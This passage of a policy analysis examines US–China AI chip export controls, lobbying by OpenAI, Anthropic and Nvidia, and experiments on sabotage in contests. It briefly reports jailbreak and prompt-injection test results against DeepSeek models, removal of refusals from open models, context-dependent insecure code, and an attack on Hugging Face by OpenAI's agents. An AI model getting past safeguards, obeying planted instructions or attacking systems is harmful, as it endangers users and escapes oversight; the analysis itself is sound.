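BIS credited the text of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

### What the controls have achieved

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has argued against selling H200s to China, estimates that rented foreign chips supply 24% of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. According to the institute's figures in *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), from a German investors' site, China should have computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026 and was on course to add 1.3 million in 2027, about half of that by renting abroad.

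If the new rule halves that growth in rented chips, China will end 2027 with about 11% less computing power than it would otherwise have had, a delay of about three months. If the rule stops the growth completely, the shortfall will be 22% and the delay six months. These delays are meaningful because the best Chinese models are only months behind, though a model's quality also depends on factors other than computing power. The calculation leaves out existing rentals, which the rule could also end.

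The starting figures are uncertain because much of the trade is secret. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is about 750,000 chips. If many are recent models, they would account for most of the institute's total, leaving little of it for rented, licensed and Chinese-made chips, so at least one of the estimates is probably wrong.

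Between December 2025 and May 2026, the government also approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Some of these chips may not have been shipped, and Chinese analysts have since described a halt in H200 deliveries. Still, a government trying to keep the largest possible lead would be unlikely to approve sales on this scale.

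The clearest sign that the controls hurt their targets is that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The controls also give Chinese firms a reason to replace American suppliers. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* reports that Huawei has brought its next AI chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted the industry analyst Xiang Ligang in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. He expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to last "for quite some time" but thinks China can compete on cheap, practical AI.

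American suppliers have also lost money under a policy that protects another American industry. In 2024, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that earlier export controls had reduced the combined market value of the affected suppliers by about $130 billion, and that these suppliers had also lost revenue and bank credit.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. The document called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, and proposed that the United States and its closest partners ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. It also asked for relief from US states' AI laws and warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI used the danger from China to argue for fewer rules on itself and more on its competitors. A company might argue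 for both because it sincerely fears a Chinese victory, or because it wants an advantage over Chinese competitors.

In July 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning American officials about powerful Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the American companies have real safety concerns and also "some commercial anxiety". She found it suspicious that they were calling for pacing just as Chinese models undercut their prices. But the calls also followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so a safety motive would explain the timing equally well.

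OpenAI's position on chips has been less steady. By October it had stopped pressing for tight controls, aides and lobbyists told Politico. In *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*, Stan (2026) quotes one of them as saying, "Silence is doing Nvidia's work for it." OpenAI needs many Nvidia chips, which might explain its reluctance to offend the company.

Three weeks later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had privately told legislators it supported stricter chip controls. The legislators were considering three bills, all of which Anthropic had already endorsed (Kasanmascheff, *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*). The Chip Security Act would require ways to check where exported chips are. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review chip sales to China. OpenAI publicly explained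 its support by saying that a lead in chips lets American developers pace their work responsibly and gives governments time to improve safety standards.

That argument holds only if the developers use the lead for safety work. If export controls put China another four months behind, American companies could use the time to test their models or to release better ones sooner. The three bills restrict chips and don't require any American developer to slow down, so OpenAI could get the lead without giving anything up. Its support for the controls would be much better evidence of the motive it claims if it also accepted a binding limit on its own speed.

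Nvidia has the opposite interest, since it gains when Chinese companies can buy its chips. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, called the controls a failure in 2025 and argued that they had encouraged Chinese competitors. He also said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, and on 3 December Huang told a Senate committee that he did believe smuggling happens. Nvidia has built software that can show which country a chip is in, but opposes a law that would make such checks compulsory, Reuters reports.

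Huang could be right that controls speed up China's own chip industry, just as DuPont was right about CFCs in 1988 even though it had substitutes to sell. But his denials of smuggling show that downplaying a danger can be as profitable as emphasizing it.

### Testing the warnings about Chinese models

The warnings about Chinese models mix risks that come from China with risks that come from publishing weights.

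The privacy risk depends on how people use DeepSeek's model. Someone who uses the company's app sends data to a Chinese company, which has to obey Chinese law. A hospital that runs the published model on its own computers doesn't have to send any data to China. A ban on the app would deal with this risk, while a ban on the model would also remove a cheap competitor.

There is better evidence that Chinese models have weak safeguards. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow hostile instructions planted in the material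 they were given. The Commerce Department is not a neutral party, and DeepSeek has released newer models since, but other researchers can repeat the tests because the weights are public.

Hidden flaws are harder to judge. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious security holes 19% of the time, and 27% of the time when the user described the customer as an industrial plant in Tibet. This pattern is worrying for a company that relies on the code, but CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had introduced it deliberately. It thought the pattern might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line.

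Misuse by criminals or terrorists comes from open weights, whoever publishes them. Catherine Flick, a professor of technology ethics, told Tom's Hardware that people already circulate versions of open models with the refusals removed. They can do the same to an American model. A rule aimed at this risk should therefore depend on what a model can do, and should cover Amazon's open models as well as Moonshot's. A developer that wants the rule only for Chinese models has to explain why being Chinese makes a model more dangerous.

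Restricting Chinese open models would also do little to limit the Chinese army's use of AI, because the army can use Chinese models whether or not their developers publish them. It can also use American models. In 2024, researchers linked to the army described adapting Llama, Meta's open-weight model, for intelligence work.

The last complaint is about distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. Anthropic said that copied models may lack its safeguards and that the episode strengthened the case for chip controls. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek.

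Only Anthropic has the records, so outsiders can't easily check the number of exchanges or measure how much the copying helped. If each exchange averaged 2,000 of the text fragments that models learn from, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion fragments, or about 0.2% of what DeepSeek-V3 learned from. Selected answers can still help far more than ordinary text in the later stages of training. The complaint is probably at least partly true, but the harm is mostly commercial. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reported in November that both American companies had tightened their rules against such copying, which requires no new law.

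### How Beijing and Washington read each other

Chinese officials treat American security arguments as a cover for holding China back. After the November rule, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United States was stretching the idea of national security too far and breaking understandings between the two countries, according to Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

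Sullivan's speech supports this reading, since he said the aim was a large lead. Even so, some Chinese experts take the danger of AI seriously. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, joined the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others in stating that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, complained before the Paris AI summit of February 2025 that bad relations between the two countries were hindering efforts to manage the risks.

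American sceptics read China's proposals in much the same way. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

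The sceptics have a point about China's interests. China is behind in chips, so it would gain if others shared technology and removed export controls. It would also gain from a cap on capability, like the follower in the earlier example. Yet China already restrains its own developers in ways the United States doesn't. Since 2023, companies there have had to register many generative AI services with the government and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. These rules mostly concern political content, so they are weak evidence that Beijing fears losing control of AI, but they make it hard to argue that China lets its companies do as they like.

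Chinese companies also do some safety work. Zhipu signed the international safety commitments that governments negotiated in Seoul in 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set that December. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported in November 2026 that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had set up an Alignment and Preparedness team. Making a promise or setting up a team takes little effort, and DeepSeek and Zhipu both received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's safety index of July 2025. Meta and xAI received only a D, however, so nationality does not fully explain the grades.

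In September 2026 the two governments agreed to talk. Before anything was settled, an OpenAI executive was only "cautiously optimistic" about working with China and called communication a starting place (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*). On 25 September, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and said both sides had agreed on that name. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference may be only diplomatic habit, since Trump's officials now say "super intelligence" for AI in general. But it could matter later if one side thinks the talks are about systems far beyond human ability and the other thinks they cover everything, including chips.

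An incident channel is a sensible place to start because neither country has to slow down to use it. For the same reason, agreeing to one reveals little about whether either country would accept a limit.

### When a control reaches an ally

American restrictions can also affect friendly countries. In June 2026, the United States restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 as part of an episode in which Anthropic had to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks. Britain has since reviewed its dependence on American AI.

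The restriction did little to slow Chinese developers, who have never needed permission to use Claude to build their own models. Anthropic had also already barred Chinese-owned companies from its services in 2025. The restriction did hurt Anthropic and its customers abroad. A British bank that has lost access to a model overnight has a good reason to prefer one it can run on its own computers, and most of the strongest models of that kind are Chinese. The restriction was meant to protect America's lead, but it could send customers to Chinese developers.

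### The argument for dropping safety rules

Sacks accuses Anthropic of using safety arguments to slow its rivals, but many companies and politicians cite competition with a rival as a reason to oppose safety rules. In 2025, supporters of the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that year that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

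In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country can make itself more secure by dropping safety rules to get ahead in AI. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks this belief rests on three assumptions: that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that safety rules slow innovation substantially, and that a country that gets ahead without them will be more secure. He rejects all three. If both countries reason this way, each drops its rules because the other might, and both end up in more danger.

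He challenges the first assumption by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. That period ended in early 2025, and the gap looked much wider in late 2026. His broader point still holds, because even the wider gap is a matter of months. But it is also an argument against strict rules in only one country. If China can match a dangerous American model within months, an American rule can only delay the danger unless China adopts a similar one.

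His case against the second assumption is weaker. Abiri claims that investment flows towards regulated markets, whereas Jia and colleagues found the opposite for European start-ups after the GDPR. He also credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD, but both companies also received large subsidies.

Some safety rules would slow American developers much more than others. Suppose safety duties take 5% of an American developer's research effort and its Chinese rival has none. The American company loses about 18 days a year, so a six-month lead would last ten years if nothing else changed. A rule that holds back each new model for 60 to 90 days could erase the same lead after two or three models. The argument that safety rules help China catch up is therefore a poor reason to reject reporting and testing duties, but a serious objection to long delays that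 bind only one side.

Whether one accepts the third assumption depends on which danger one fears most. Abiri thinks deregulation would leave everyone more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that nobody controls. Someone who thinks these dangers are small and Chinese dominance is a large one would accept more risk to keep the United States ahead. Roussel and colleagues' model depends on the same comparison, and neither government has said publicly how it weighs these dangers.

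### Slowing a rival by threat

A state that can't persuade its rival to slow down might threaten it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country came close to building an AI that would let it dominate its rivals, they would sabotage the project, first through espionage and cyberattacks and in the extreme case by attacking data centres. This threat is meant to deter every country from trying for such a lead. Hendrycks and his colleagues think the great powers are already roughly in this position, and want them to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack.

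The idea has an advantage over a treaty because neither government has to trust the other's promise. They also don't have to agree about the danger. One may fear losing control of AI and the other only its rival's dominance, but both would still have a reason to stop a runaway project.

Sabotaging a rival's AI project can do great harm if a government misjudges the threat. Suppose it puts the harm of being dominated at 100, believes sabotage would prevent it 60% of the time, and expects retaliation to do 30 units of harm. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the chance that the rival is about to gain a decisive lead is above 50%. A government that misreads an ordinary training run and puts that chance at 60%, when it is really 10%, would start a conflict that the true odds did not justify. Such errors are more likely because software progress is harder to observe than a missile silo, and a country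 that expects sabotage will hide its work or spread it out. Letting a rival see enough to know that no decisive lead is near would reduce that risk, but it would also help the rival choose targets for sabotage.

Deterrence also gives each government a new reason to exaggerate the danger of the other's AI project. To justify sabotage to its allies, a government would have to call the rival project a danger to the world, and it could say this about any project that was merely ahead of its own.

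## Interviews, text analyses and experiments

Companies and governments have reasons to exaggerate a danger, and their public conduct rarely shows whether they are doing so. Researchers have tried to find out by interviewing people who watch the lobbying, analysing what companies write, and running laboratory contests in which they know what each participant stands to gain.

### What policy experts see

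For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts in January and February 2024 about how companies influence American policy on general-purpose AI. They held 17 interviews, one with a group. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, but nobody who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

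| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Hold private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research and supply computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or pick flattering examples | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
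| Media capture | Pay for sponsored articles and co-host events | 7 |

The counts show which channels the experts thought important when prompted, but not how often companies use those channels or whether they work. The counts are also dated. Only four experts named donations and gifts, and that was before AI companies and their investors committed more than $100 million to election campaigns.

Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted it was happening. One said developers weren't trying to build barriers through regulation because they hadn't yet sold their products successfully. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The other thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion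 dollars. This is a good argument about startups, but it doesn't apply to a rule that burdens a rich rival or an open-weight developer.

A former congressional staffer came closer to Sacks's accusation, saying that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that they don't have to spend more while their competitors catch up. Karpf made the same objection to Anthropic's proposals two years later. Another expert thought some companies really did want to put public health and safety first.

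The interviews offer little support for the idea that companies commonly pushed for strict rules to slow rivals in early 2024, but they can't rule it out. Wei and colleagues found the experts through lists, searches and personal referrals, so the sample wasn't random. Even if it had been, three interviews out of 17 would be compatible with anything from about 4% to 43% of such experts raising the subject. The experts were also outsiders, who can learn about a company's meetings more easily than about its motives.

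Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They named 14 different goals for regulation, from preventing harm to legal certainty, which makes it hard to meet Carpenter and Moss's demand for a definite statement of the public interest.

### How worried experts are about the race

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers in between. The study ran between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. They rated how much harm each of 24 risks would do over five years, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about.

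One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5, tied with two others for the highest rating. They gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical, cost-effective precautions, they estimated the chance at about 7%.

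The panel was just as worried about AI concentrating power in a few hands. It rated this risk at 3.47 and put the chance of catastrophe at 18%, falling only to 11% with precautions. Amodei could cite the panel's concern about racing, and Sacks could cite its concern about concentrated power. A rule that slowed the race by removing competitors might reduce the risk from racing but increase the risk of concentrated power.

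The percentages are opinions and are probably too high. People who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be more worried than their peers, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than successful forecasters do. They also left the experts to imagine what the practical precautions would be.

The experts did not rate lobbying, so when Saeri and colleagues argue in their discussion that competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker regulation, they are giving their own interpretation. The study is more useful for judging whether the warnings are true than for explaining why companies give them. It shows that many people outside the frontier developers share the fear of a race, so commercial interest can't be its only source.

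### Safety as an argument against regulation

*AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), by the philosopher Thomas Metcalf, makes the general case that companies could bend AI safety rules to their own benefit. As Dickinson summarises it, Metcalf thinks AI is especially open to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. The same conditions would help a company whether it wanted strict rules, weak rules or none.

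Companies' own writing can at least show which of these they asked for. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examined policy submissions, blog posts and safety frameworks, and argued that companies use safety work to hold off binding laws. Their main example is testing models for dangerous capabilities. In their safety frameworks, companies treat these tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. But in 2023 OpenAI told the American government that the science behind the tests was "nascent". Amodei used the same word in his 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, as a reason not to pass overly prescriptive laws too early. Yew and Judge think the two claims work together, because treating the tests as rigorous makes voluntary commitments look sufficient, while calling the science nascent makes a law look premature.

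The claims are compatible, though, because a test can be good enough for a company that can replace it next month and still be too crude to write into a statute. Amodei has since called for a law with government-approved evaluators. One would expect this if he had sincerely thought the science too young in 2024, but also if Anthropic's interests had changed.

Yew and Judge don't say that the safety work is useless or that companies are lying about it. They don't explain how they chose the statements, and they don't count those that contradict their argument, so their article shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

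The pattern mostly concerns escaping regulation, but one example is relevant to rivalry between developers. In 2021 Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of the AI Act because it was important to innovation, and the final law exempts many open-source systems. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for similar exceptions in SB 1047. A duty to recall published weights would favour closed developers over open ones. Exemptions like these have the opposite effect, so appeals to innovation deserve the same scrutiny as appeals to safety.

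Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched news articles about large international AI events for methods of corporate influence. They found 27 established patterns of corporate capture and compared the AI companies' techniques to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles can show that a technique is in use but, like famous historical cases, are a poor guide to how often it is used.

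### What companies cite when they write to regulators

Before an American agency issues a rule, it must usually invite public comments. Legal scholars have worried that companies could use these comments to bury regulators in technical information that only the companies understand. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected the comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. After removing very short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, they had 2,664, including 709 from businesses. They used a language model to find citations in the comments, checked its results against comments they had marked by hand, and compared the groups while holding comment length constant.

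| Who wrote the comment | Citations compared with a business | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times as many | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.2 times as many | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times as many | 6.7 |
| Business | – | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.6 times as many | 2.5 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did, and trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources. Self-citation was no more typical of businesses than of other groups. Thirty-eight organisations of several kinds produced 55% of all self-citations.

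These results are evidence against the view that companies overwhelm regulators with research, at least in public comments. Tran and colleagues also say that businesses' sparse citations conflict with their calls for evidence-based policy. This seems too strong, because a developer can describe its own tests in detail without citing anything, and a comment full of citations can still be misleading. The businesses also come from many industries, so the averages are weak evidence about the handful of frontier developers. Most importantly, Tran and colleagues counted citations without examining what each was meant to support, so their results can't show which companies warned of danger or whose costs they wanted to raise.

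Influence is even harder to trace. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may mention a comment only to protect its rule in court.

### Paying to hold a rival back

A laboratory experiment avoids the problem of hidden motives, because the researchers decide what each person can win. *Sabotage in Contests* (2015), a research review by Subhasish Chowdhury and Oliver Gürtler, defines sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's chance of winning.

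In *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2011), Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch had some participants play employers, who set the pay, and others play workers competing for the higher wage. The workers chose how hard to work and how much of their competitors' output to destroy, and paid for both. A bigger gap between the winner's and the losers' pay led them to work harder and destroy more. If AI developers behave similarly, an enormous prize should give them more reason both to build better models and to obstruct each other.

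In an experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch, participants harmed rivals less when the instructions called this "sabotage" than when the wording was neutral. So people seem more reluctant to harm a rival when the act has an ugly name. A safety argument could remove that reluctance by giving the same act a respectable name, although Harbring and Irlenbusch didn't test this.

In theory, having more rivals should weaken the motive to slow any one of them. If two equal contestants compete for a prize of 100, removing one raises the other's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, which is worth 50. With five equal contestants, removing one raises a contestant's chance only from 20% to 25%, which is worth 5, because the other three each gain as much. In an earlier experiment, *How Many Winners Are Good to Have?* (2008), Harbring and Irlenbusch varied the size of the group and found that behaviour hardly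 changed, so the theory may overstate the effect.

A law can also affect several rivals at once. If three of the five contestants couldn't meet a new safety rule, the remaining two would each have a 50% chance of winning, a gain worth 30. A developer with many competitors might therefore see little point in obstructing any one of them, but still find it worthwhile to lobby for a rule that most of them would fail.

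Chowdhury and Gürtler also report that contestants mostly sabotage the ablest competitor. This suggests looking for followers trying to hold back the leader, for instance with a cap on capability, whereas Sacks accuses Anthropic of the opposite. But the ablest competitor isn't always the most threatening one in a market, where a cheaper product can take customers from a better one.

*Tournaments and Office Politics* (2010), by the economists Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Matthews and John Schirm, is the experiment that most resembles a quarrel over safety. Participants addressed and filled envelopes, then counted and graded each other's work. When the best performer won a bonus, participants were more likely to give their competitors unfairly low marks. They also worked less hard, apparently because they expected the same treatment. A developer that publicly judges a rival's model to be unsafe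 has a similar conflict of interest, which is a reason to leave such judgements to an evaluator who doesn't compete with either company.

These experiments show how people respond when obstructing a rival is profitable and simple. They leave out lobbyists, regulators and any real danger to the public. In most of them, sabotage only does harm, whereas slowing a reckless AI developer could prevent a disaster.

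### Interested warnings and war games

Other experiments have tested whether anyone can learn from a warning from an interested party. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang, in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006), had participants play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game, in which an informed sender advises a receiver. The more the players' interests diverged, the less information got through, as the theory predicts. But senders were more truthful, and receivers more trusting, than the theory predicts.

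A regulator would therefore be unwise to ignore a developer's warning just because the developer might gain from it. It is less clear how much honesty to expect from a company, since its stakes are far larger than those in a laboratory experiment and it can hire people to refine its message.

War games add governments and danger but are less controlled than laboratory experiments. In *Intelligence Rising*, players take the roles of states and AI companies and make decisions over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes what facilitators saw in 43 games. Races tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain.

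This is suggestive, but it relies on the facilitators' observations, and no comparison group played without a race. The designers also decided how dangerous AI would be in the game. Players who cooperate after learning that a race can end in catastrophe show how people might act if they accepted that danger, but rivals outside the game dispute it.

### Testing whether warnings follow market position

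None of these studies directly tests whether developers' safety claims follow their market position. Such a test would need a dated record of what each developer said about the danger, which clauses it asked for, and whom each clause would have burdened. It would also need each developer's position at the time, including its lead, its revenue and whether it published its weights. The comments that Tran and colleagues collected would be a useful start, because many organisations commented more than once. Someone would have to classify the requests without knowing who had made them.

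Private requests would matter as much as public ones. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and Anthropic's leaked bill was weaker than its published framework.

Submissions would be most informative around the times when a developer's competitive position changed. Suppose a company loses its lead, and the share of its submissions that ask for strict rules rises by 20 percentage points. If the share also rises by 15 points among companies whose competitive position hasn't changed, perhaps because a new model has alarmed everyone, then the lost lead explains at most about 5 points, assuming the alarm affected all the companies equally. OpenAI's reversal on licences can't serve as such a test by itself, because the administration changed over the same period. There are so few frontier developers that there may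 not be enough changes in competitive position to give a firm answer.

Even a strong link wouldn't prove bad faith, because the company with the most capable model is often the first to see a new danger, so honest warnings could also come mainly from leaders. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare clauses that reduce the danger equally but burden different companies. It would be hard to defend a developer that consistently preferred the version that hurt its rivals. If the developer accepted either version, critics would have good reason to believe it.

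An experiment could test the same choice more cleanly. Participants could compete for a prize, and one of them, the only one told how dangerous the race was, could recommend a rule to a regulator. The researchers could vary the danger and who was ahead, and see which changed the recommendation. The results would show whether people use safety arguments to slow rivals when it helps them win, but not whether Anthropic or OpenAI has done so.
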